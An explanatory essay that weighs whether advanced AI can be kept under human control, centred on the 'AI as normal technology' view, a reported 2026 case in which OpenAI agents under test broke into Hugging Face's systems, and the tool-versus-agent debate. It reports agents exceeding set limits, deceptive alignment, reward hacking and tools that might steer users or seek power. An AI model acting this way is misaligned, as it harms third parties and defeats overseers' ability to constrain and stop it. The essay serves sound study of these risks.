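# Can advanced AI be kept under human control as a tool, and what would that take?

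## What it would mean to keep AI as a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described artificial intelligence (AI) as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They added that control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they meant something like electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades and which people don't regard as a rival species.

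For years most public attention went to AI systems that answer a prompt with text, images or code, but developers have since moved towards systems that browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing a large group of such systems when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human had directed the individual steps of the break-in. Some people conclude from such events that lasting control will depend on systems that advise but do not act, on science not yet done, or on laws that limit development, while others think the company neglected ordinary security.

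### Four claims in one sentence

Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence joins four claims:

1. People can keep advanced AI under control.
2. They should.
3. Doing so takes no drastic policy.
4. Doing so takes no technical breakthrough.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Known methods and ordinary rules may be enough for control, but firms may be too careless or hurried to apply them, so people do not keep control in practice. Or the methods may exist, but firms use them only when a severe law forces them to, in which case only the claim about policy is false. Or governments may need no unusual powers because what is missing is scientific knowledge. Someone who expects machines to judge fairly where people judge badly could also accept every other claim and still doubt that people should keep control of all decisions.

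Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their view in ways that are easy to overlook. They call it a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. They predict what they consider the median outcome in a world where AI is far more advanced than it is now, but they give no probabilities. They exclude military AI and decline to say what comes after that world. They also set aside superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, because they find the usual concept incoherent. So a reader may accept their median prediction and still want protection against a much worse outcome that has, say, a one in ten chance of happening.

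### Control, and the loss of it

The UN General Assembly set up the Panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), published when the Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, treats control as lost when people can't reliably direct an AI system that acts on its own, constrain it or stop it. Control is then the ability to do all three. Directing a system means getting it to do what one asks, constraining it means keeping it within limits while it does so, and stopping it means ending its activity at will.

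A company can have one of these abilities without another. OpenAI halted the activity in July 2026, but only after its agents had gone outside the limits the company had set. The word "reliably" also matters, because one successful stop does not establish that the next will work. The Panel made this point about the incident, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

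Journalists often use the phrase more loosely. The Hindustan Times applies "loss-of-control incident" to any case in which a system acts outside its intended rules or oversight and so becomes hard to stop, steer or reverse. Such an incident may last an hour and do no lasting damage, whereas the Panel's definition describes an ongoing condition. A rising count of incidents is evidence about that condition but does not measure it.

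People may also want society to keep control over its own affairs for good, across many AI systems with many owners. This goes beyond an off switch, which gives an operator control over one system today. According to the Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this larger issue at a summit in November 2026 when he asked AI developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

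Neither kind of control guarantees the other. An operator can lose control of a system for a weekend without any permanent loss to society. A company might also have perfect control of its systems and use them to gain a position that no government or competitor can check. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise has separate chapters on the control of AI systems and on societal resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

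### A route planner and a vehicle that drives

A route planner shows a driver three ways to the station and recommends one, but the driver still decides which to take. If the planner's map is out of date and the road is flooded, the driver sees the water and turns round. A self-driving car is given only the destination, and it picks the road, steers and brakes. If its map has the same error, the car drives into the water unless some other part of the system catches the mistake.

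The planner is a tool in the narrow sense, meaning AI that informs people or carries out bounded tasks while they make the important decisions. The self-driving vehicle is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human intervention. A writer for the United Nations University notes that agents carry a different risk from chatbots because they can take wrong actions, not just give wrong answers.

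Many systems lie between the two. Automatic parking acts, but only within a few metres and for half a minute. A planner can gain a lot of influence over traffic without steering any car, if drivers stop looking at the road and follow whatever it recommends.

Some writers object to calling AI an "agent" at all. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who has said that AI is an agent and not a tool because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently cannot do. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a Social Europe essay on the OpenAI case, reserves agency for beings that originate their own goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. This test is hard to apply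 to the case, because a minority of OpenAI's agents did decline to take part and produced text calling the attack unethical. Much of this dispute can be set aside when the question is control, because a system with no goals of its own can still cause harm, and people need the same means of stopping it whether or not it is an agent.

A more important ambiguity is whether "tool" includes systems that act on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word broadly enough to cover a self-driving car as well as a route planner, as long as people control the overall system. Self-driving cars are among their main examples of a technology that firms and regulators have handled well, and they discuss ways to make agents' activity visible to the people in charge. Those who propose building tools *instead of* agents use the word more strictly and would exclude the car. Evidence that agents misbehave therefore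 directly supports the stricter proposal, but it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor only if people cannot contain the misbehaviour by ordinary means.

### Good aims and good fences

Alignment means making a system's own aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. External safeguards are limits that people place around a system, such as permissions, isolation from networks, monitoring and shutdown, and they do not rely on the system's aims being right. Saying that a system has an "aim" need not imply that it has a mind. The Panel explained that it used words like "goal" as shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour, but *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) complains that the Panel still slips into attributing motives.

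Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving vehicle to reach the station quickly. An aligned vehicle drives briskly and obeys traffic law. A misaligned one, whose training rewarded only arrival time, cuts across the pavement. A speed limiter, a map of permitted roads and a remote stop would prevent much of the harm without changing the vehicle's goal. Alignment and external limits can therefore partly substitute for each other, because gaps in the limits do little damage when the vehicle's goals are sound, and tight limits leave a vehicle with bad goals little room to cause harm.

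Technical controls can only partly substitute for alignment. One reason is that restrictions tight enough to make any aim harmless also prevent most useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person must approve every action, either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the customers. But a developer who relies on alignment alone has no other protection if the training went wrong. The Panel accepts, in a line that Tucker and colleagues quote, that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, so it favours several layers of protection.

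The Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's distinction between misalignment and ordinary error. Greater competence helps when a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, but it makes matters worse when the system steadily pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, because the system then pursues that goal more effectively. Safeguards that contained a less capable system may therefore fail to contain a more capable one with the same goals.

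In the United Nations announcement of the brief, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions that together could cause people to lose control: a system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment allows it to. Alignment addresses the goal, limits on what developers build address capability, and external safeguards address the environment. People disagree about which of these to rely on. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. The same event can be seen as a security problem or an alignment problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a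 security issue and later as misaligned conduct.

### How drastic is drastic?

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson took up the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted much of its economics but argued that AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including rules that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

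- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens parties who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention doesn't need to have all of these features. The more of them it has, the stronger its justification must be, and precaution carries more weight when a less restrictive alternative would work.

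Liability is among the mildest measures. Under existing law, a court makes the firm that caused a harm pay for it afterwards. The Panel notes that it can be hard to prove causation and settle what counts as reasonable care, and that losses may be too large for one company to cover. Audits come next. They are slightly precautionary because they burden firms before any harm occurs, but they forbid little, and Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing among the measures that both camps support.

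How restrictive licensing is depends on what needs the licence. Both authors approve of regulators who can revoke a company's permission to run driverless cars, and they count the supervision of medical devices as ordinary regulation. They place a government licence for each new general-purpose model well up the scale of precaution and burden, because it would restrict every developer in order to stop a few malicious users and would give officials continuing authority over research and products. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a call for measures that would have nearly the same effect. The Hindustan Times reports that it asks for mandatory tests before release and a legal bar on systems that fail them. A ban on developing AI beyond some level ranks highest for both precaution and burden.

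A ban on advanced AI need not be drastic in how it is adopted. A parliament that votes for one after public debate has followed normal procedure, while a president who orders mild safety tests by decree has bypassed it. The word "drastic" is therefore less precise than it first appears, because it can describe either a policy's content or the way it was adopted.

How the burden criterion applies also depends on the danger a rule addresses. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply was about misuse, where a criminal uses the model to do harm and the developer is only indirectly involved. But if a model breaks into another company during testing, the developer trained it, set its task and built the environment meant to contain it, and Tucker and colleagues insist that the developer is responsible. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, then, the same licensing rule is less extraordinary as a guard against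 loss of control than against misuse.

### Engineering or breakthrough

A task can reasonably be called engineering, rather than a breakthrough, if a competent team with enough time and money could write down the steps today and each step already works somewhere. "Least privilege" meets this test. The operator gives each program only the access its task requires, as security staff have long done with employees. Circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically once it crosses a threshold, also meet the test, as do designs that let people reverse an action. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's document includes least privilege, auditability and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents.

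Alignment for superintelligence fails the test, according to a safety researcher who works on it. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in a 2026 post, quoted by the Hindustan Times, that "we do not yet have a plan" for it. Other problems are harder to classify. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, calls for adapting existing safeguards and developing new ones that stay effective as agents grow more capable. Nobody can yet tell how much of the work on new safeguards is steady engineering.

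The answer also depends on the standard of success. In July 2026 the Panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, the news outlet Rudaw reported. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they regard a guarantee as an unrealistic goal and hold that safety research has already produced many ways to make accidents less likely. Aviation also aims to make accidents less likely rather than impossible. That standard is good where society can survive a failure and learn from it, but poor where the first serious failure might be permanent. Much of the dispute over breakthroughs is about which of these situations advanced AI presents.

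### Where the positions fall

The two questions, about science and about policy, divide the main positions roughly as follows.

| | Ordinary policy is enough | Control needs drastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Known methods are enough** | Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary regulation and resilience. Tucker and colleagues: corporate liability and careful security engineering. | Thompson: limits on which products companies may release. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders: a legal bar on systems that fail tests. |
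| **Control needs a breakthrough** | Alignment research alongside continued development, under voluntary commitments. | A legal halt to development until the science exists. |

Several people and proposals fit in two cells. The plan to build tools instead of agents starts in the upper left, since engineers know how to make systems that only advise. But if agents sell better, some firm will build them, and the plan will need a law to stop that firm, which moves it to the upper right. Russell's question about keeping power forever puts him in the lower row, but he has also pointed to the Finnish and Norwegian proposal in the upper right.

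Hubinger's remark puts him in the lower row but doesn't settle which column he belongs in. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, also fits the lower row but either column, since it treats governance and technical progress on alignment as equally urgent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are even harder to place. By September 2026, all three had joined calls to slow the development of more powerful systems, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. A slowdown that the companies arrange among themselves would belong in the left column, and one that governments enforce before harm occurs would belong in the right.

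## The case that ordinary institutions are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor belong in the upper-left cell of that table for two reasons. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes would have serious consequences, which gives institutions time to adapt. They also think people already have many workable ways to control capable systems, and that customers and regulators will insist on them. Their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't clearly separate these reasons, but in September 2025 they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the two arguments barely overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other. Most of the historical evidence in the first essay supports the first reason, but the question of control depends mainly on the second.

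### Four stages, four speeds

People often speak of "AI progress" as a single thing. Narayanan and Kapoor divide it into four:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns a method into a product that people can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. It can require new company structures, new habits and new laws.

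Narayanan's (2026) keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, used programming as an example of how AI is adopted in steps. First, models become better at code. Companies then build coding agents on top of them, and programmers learn by trial how to produce sound software with the agents. Finally, firms reorganise around the agents. Narayanan thinks this last step takes decades and has not really begun even in software, where people took up AI early.

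His model for the slow last step is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, gears and belts carried power from one large engine to every machine. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one, kept everything else and gained little. The gains came once they put power wherever they needed it, laid out the floor as a production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the benefit didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

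They find early signs of the same lag in AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, but most used it seldom, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI raised output by about a quarter in the hours people used it. The survey is two years old and use has grown since, but it still shows that the number of users is a poor measure of how much a technology has changed people's work.

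From this they draw their central claim, that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If that is right, even very fast progress in methods changes little until someone builds a product and an organisation buys it and comes to rely on it. A manager, a regulator or a court can intervene at each step.

### Where errors are costly

AI should spread most slowly where mistakes do the most damage. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as scores for criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the organisations still used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. They rarely used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think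 safety is a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in conditions its testers did not consider.

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers had trained the model partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, such a prescription shows that the doctor had recognised the illness, but on a ward the tool has to warn the doctor before there is any prescription to record. The case is good evidence that complex models are hard to test, but weaker evidence that this difficulty keeps them out of use, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed.

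Self-driving cars fit the argument better. As a car improves, it can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers use to improve it further. This loop took them over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess through a similar loop of playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. A chess program can lose a million games harmlessly, but a car company cannot put a million unproven cars on the road, so each round could be only somewhat larger than the last.

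Much of the knowledge that AI would need for other work is also hard to collect quickly. Employees never write down a lot of what they know, and firms are reluctant to share what is written down with AI companies. Some of the knowledge does not exist yet and would have to come from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, which societies limit for good reason.

Where caution and slow learning aren't enough, regulators add limits. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor offer these curbs as a model for new areas of risk. Because the curbs came only after the crash, the model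 suits failures that a society can survive.

### Between approving every step and letting go

Slow diffusion would give people more time, but they would still need ways to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think debate about control focuses too much on two extremes, in which either developers align a model and then leave safety decisions to it, or a person approves every action. They see a limited role for both, but expect most practical control to come from arrangements in between.

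Auditors check, before release or at intervals afterwards, whether a system does what its makers claim. Monitoring tracks the system while it runs and brings in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe makes a malfunctioning system default to a harmless state, as a railway signal turns red when it loses power. Engineers also duplicate critical components and check AI-written code with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

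Safety researchers have added methods specific to AI. One language model can check whether another's proposed action is safe. A system can learn to pass a decision to a person when it is uncertain or the stakes are high. A simple, reliable system can oversee a more capable but less reliable one. Operators already use narrow automatic tools to handle events that move too fast for people, as in a nuclear reactor, while keeping control of the whole.

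Much of this long list has worked in other fields for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that there are many ideas, not to show how well each would work against a very capable agent. They also write that control becomes much more tractable *if* AI systems turn out not to be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Their reasons for expecting this depend on a distinction between capability and power, and a reader who rejects that distinction has less reason to trust the list.

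If they are right, supervision will become a large part of human work. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual labour, while factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. They quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect the vehicle, keep food at the right temperature, secure the load and talk to customers. Software may take over motorway driving long before it takes over these other tasks. People will also spend more time specifying what they want, which already takes a surprising share of the effort when they hire an outside software firm.

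By July 2026 Narayanan could test this picture against programming. In 2025 he and Kapoor had described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. A year later he told the writer Yascha Mounk that AI was writing most of the code, but that the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He explained this by dividing the work into three roughly equal parts, which he calls the "decide, execute, deliver" sandwich: deciding which problem to solve and how; writing and fixing the code; and checking the result, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for it. He says AI has shortened the second part, and the time saved now goes to the first and third.

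Mounk doubted that people would keep doing the outer layers of the work. He said that firms' need for someone to blame when things go wrong may only be a habit of existing firms, and that a company designed around AI from the start might replace much of the human judgment. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who share his view of the pace but expect a larger transformation in the end. His evidence from software shows that rapid automation of one task can leave people in charge of the work around it, but not that they will stay in charge once AI also becomes good at deciding and checking. Accountability doesn't guarantee control either, since an engineer can take responsibility for code she hasn't understood.

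### Who would insist on it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this division of labour to come mainly from market forces. Poorly controlled AI makes little business sense, because a firm whose AI keeps making expensive mistakes will lose money. They acknowledge that firms will always be tempted to remove human checks and let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but they think the resulting loss of control will itself deter firms from going too far.

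They don't expect markets to do this on their own. Companies have competed by cutting safety in clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each industry, a firm could save money on safety while workers or customers bore the consequences, and customers could rarely judge the danger. Regulation ended this kind of competition by making companies bear those consequences, through inspections and standards, liability for harm, and labels that told buyers what they were getting.

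Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is again self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously, was open about safety and had the best safety record, and it came to lead the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accuse of testing on its customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success. Four companies are too few to rule out other causes, but Cruise's loss of its licence is direct evidence that an ordinary regulator can stop a careless operator.

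They also report a case in which these pressures failed. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, competition from TikTok made the neglect worse, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace the fault in a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but nobody can easily trace a teenager's depression or a country's polarisation to a ranking algorithm, and researchers still dispute the link. Car safety standards also had a century to develop, and in the early decades people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

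Loss of control could resemble either case. Ordinary institutions look well suited to dealing with an agent that breaks into another company, because the break-in leaves an identifiable victim and a record for investigators, much as a crash does. They look much less suited to a gradual loss of control, in which thousands of firms hand over decisions until no one can take them back, because there may be no single failure to investigate and no obvious defendant.

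Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another limit of market discipline. Bankruptcy comes too late if a careless company is large enough to ruin others along with itself. They imagine one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. *AI is not normal technology* adds that companies racing to build the most capable system have a reason to tolerate errors to move faster, even if they care about safety, and that a model that rarely makes errors can still do great harm with a single one.

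They expect less of a race between countries, because an AI accident mainly hurts the country that permits it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race. Its accidents were local and caused a strong public backlash that held the industry back in many countries. The comparison suits a hospital system or a power-grid controller better than an agent on the open internet, whose mistakes can reach a server in any country as easily as a nearby one.

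### The robot sent for paperclips

Many people who fear losing control of AI worry that a system will competently pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that power and resources would help, acquires them, and eventually turns everything into paperclips, including what people need to survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system without common sense would fail many tests before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. Organisations try new technology on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a basic feature of how technology is adopted. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

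The reply is convincing for a system that misreads instructions openly and in the same way everywhere. It is less convincing when the important task differs from the earlier ones. Epic's sepsis tool also passed its internal tests, but it failed under hospital conditions. Success on small tasks is evidence about large ones only to the extent that they are similar, and access to money, computers or infrastructure changes what a system can do.

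The reply also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Under the hypothesis of deceptive alignment, a system might appear well behaved during tests and turn harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and expect developers to look for it before release and throughout use. They argue that AI can help detect it, and that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings. They concede that the size of this advantage depends on how a system is built and how much companies invest in methods for understanding it. Here the argument depends on whether tests for deception improve as fast as the systems do, rather than on how organisations adopt technology.

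Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the most worrying designs, agents trained to maximise one objective over a long period, to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. Such agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and is notorious for producing systems that exploit the reward. One program, trained on a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

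Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that catastrophic misalignment is impossible. They call it "speculative", meaning that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and research may show that the true risk is zero. Astronomers faced the same kind of uncertainty when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, and further observation settled whether it would hit. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war depends on events that have not happened yet, so no observation today can resolve it.

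*AI is not normal technology* groups AI risk with the risk of nuclear war, since the outcome depends on billions of choices about how to use AI, on hostile users and on behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Research may be able to resolve only part of this uncertainty. It may establish whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive systems, but it can't establish in advance which companies will use that training or how carefully. For a government that must decide before the answer is known, a 2% risk calls for much the same precautions whichever kind of uncertainty is involved.

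### From slow diffusion to lasting control

Slow diffusion protects people from harms that grow as reliance on AI grows. The more doctors leave diagnoses to a chatbot, the more patients are endangered, but few doctors appear to do so. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from relying on chatbots more heavily.

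An AI system needs only access to users to cause some harms. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, gives the example of Grok, a chatbot built into a very large social media site. After the company released an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and when it was restored, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

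Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to examples like this is that "deployment is not diffusion". Making a system available to millions of people is different from millions of people changing their work around it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. This is a good answer to predictions of economic upheaval next year, but on safety it supports those who doubt that ordinary institutions are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, and a flawed product can do harm on the day of its release, whereas the benefits usually come only after organisations adapt.

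In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI slowly. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on resilience and on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They present this as a restatement of the 2025 essay, which did put the main defences against misuse outside the model. Even so, the concession means that we can't use the 40 years of electrification to estimate how soon someone will use AI to attack a power grid.

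Slow diffusion also does not limit what happens inside the developer's laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, before any customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), writing that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

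A slow transition gives people decades to build safeguards, but they may also come to depend on AI during that time, which could make control harder to maintain. No city could now switch off its electricity for a month because of problems with the grid, and an AI system that a hospital or bank has built its work around could become just as hard to remove. People will be able to stop such systems only if they deliberately preserve that ability during adoption, for example by keeping staff who can do the work without AI.

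Narayanan told Mounk that the normal tools of policy can work for AI but need to become faster. Researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media, he said, and he expects similar delays with AI. His optimism about institutions depends on AI's effects taking decades. If they took only a year or two, he said, the normal tools would be useless. In the keynote he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years.

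### Electricity, or something else?

Predicting from history requires a reference class, the group of past cases used to predict a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly choose electricity, computers and the internet. *AI is not normal technology* objects to the inference they draw from that choice. It says they move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. But a change can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from earlier changes. Slow adoption may be evidence of how institutions behave more than of what the technology is like.

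The same reply gives a reason to think that AI is unlike any earlier general-purpose technology. Earlier ones gave people better ways to act on the world, but people still did the thinking. AI can do some of the thinking and then act on the result with little further instruction. Past predictions of a radical break were mostly wrong, but that doesn't settle whether this one is, because the same reasoning would rule out every unprecedented event.

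Part of this objection doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In the guide, they deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and describe their thesis as a causal account in which a long chain of steps separates a new capability from its effects on society. Electricity is a sensible comparison for the economic part of that account, because the effort of rebuilding factories and retraining workers slowed electrification, and firms face similar effort with AI.

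The objection is stronger on control. Electric motors were dangerous, but none of them pursued a goal or looked for a way round a safety switch, so the history of electrification is a poor guide to systems that might. The essay's more relevant precedents are self-driving cars, aircraft and automated trading, which act on their own and which people have learned to manage. But each does one kind of task in a setting that regulators know well. They show that ordinary institutions can control narrow autonomous systems, but not whether the same institutions can control a general one.

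Where history is inconclusive, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the journal Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the phrase "normal technology" rightly puts that burden on those who say the coming decades of AI will be unlike anything in the history of technology. He writes that they might be right, but he isn't betting on it. He faults Narayanan and Kapoor, however, for saying too little in their later essays about the few investors who stand to profit from AI, whom he considers the obvious reason advanced AI might do runaway harm.

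Ohm's rule is better suited to deciding what to expect than to deciding what to guard against, because how much protection makes sense depends partly on how badly the normal view could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

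## The case for building tools instead of agents

Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies build systems that act on their own, and would rely on regulators, customers and engineers to control them. Other writers would address the risk earlier, when companies choose what to build. If an AI system works out what to do but people carry it out, nobody has to stop the system halfway through a harmful action. But customers may prefer a system that does the whole job.

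### Choosing an action and carrying it out

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. The institute wanted to find goals that a machine far more powerful than people could pursue without doing harm. Karnofsky put the chance that running such a machine would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 leading experts had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

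Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as starting with the same calculation, which uses the available data to find the action that would score highest on some measure. The tool then shows a person that action, along with its likely consequences and the runners-up, while the agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting the driver onto a particular road, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

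He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all software at the time either worked this way or could have. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. Wherever programmers can separate choosing an action from executing it, they can leave out the execution.

Some people objected that a system has to gather data before it can score anything, and that gathering data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can take its data as fixed and explain to people what further data would help. People could later let it skip particular approvals, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible, but a tool can gradually turn into an agent this way.

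### When advice is dangerous

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Karnofsky wanted to distinguish his tool from the oracles then being discussed, which had goals of their own and therefore needed either confinement or a very carefully designed goal of being helpful. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) responded on behalf of the group Karnofsky had criticised and classed the tool as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself.

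The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined both designs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People can confine an oracle fairly easily, and they can check some of its answers with little effort, such as mathematical solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify. But an oracle that aims to answer well might steer its users towards easy questions, as the essayist Gwern notes in a summary of the book in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It might also try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Even a flawless oracle would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

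Bostrom also doubted that a very capable tool would only advise. To find good plans, it would need a powerful search process, which might include planning how to search. That planning could lead it to options such as acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt. He argued that if agent-like behaviour may appear anyway, programmers would do better to build an agent openly, so that they can see which criteria determine its output.

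Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) focused on the explanation that a tool gives its user. A superintelligent system's best plan for ending disease would be a long series of payments, experiments and emails, and no reader could judge where they led. People would depend on the tool's summary, so safety would depend on whatever kept that summary honest, as it depends on safe goals in an agent. If the system picked summaries by whether people would later approve of them, it could favor a terrible plan with an attractive description. Armstrong's later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), added that a good plan uses the available resources well and that the most useful resource is often the AI itself, so the tool's best advice may be to put it in charge.

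These objections matter little for a route planner, or for any other advice that people can check independently, but they become serious when a plan is too complex to check. One reader replied to Armstrong that he had assumed an opaque machine, but today's most capable models are opaque. Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own, partly to find out whether research can remove this danger.

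### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes the things people want AI to do, such as translate a contract, design an aircraft or diagnose an illness, as services, meaning tasks performed for a client. He argues that no single service needs every ability, but that a large collection of them could be as capable as any general machine if it included the service of developing new ones.

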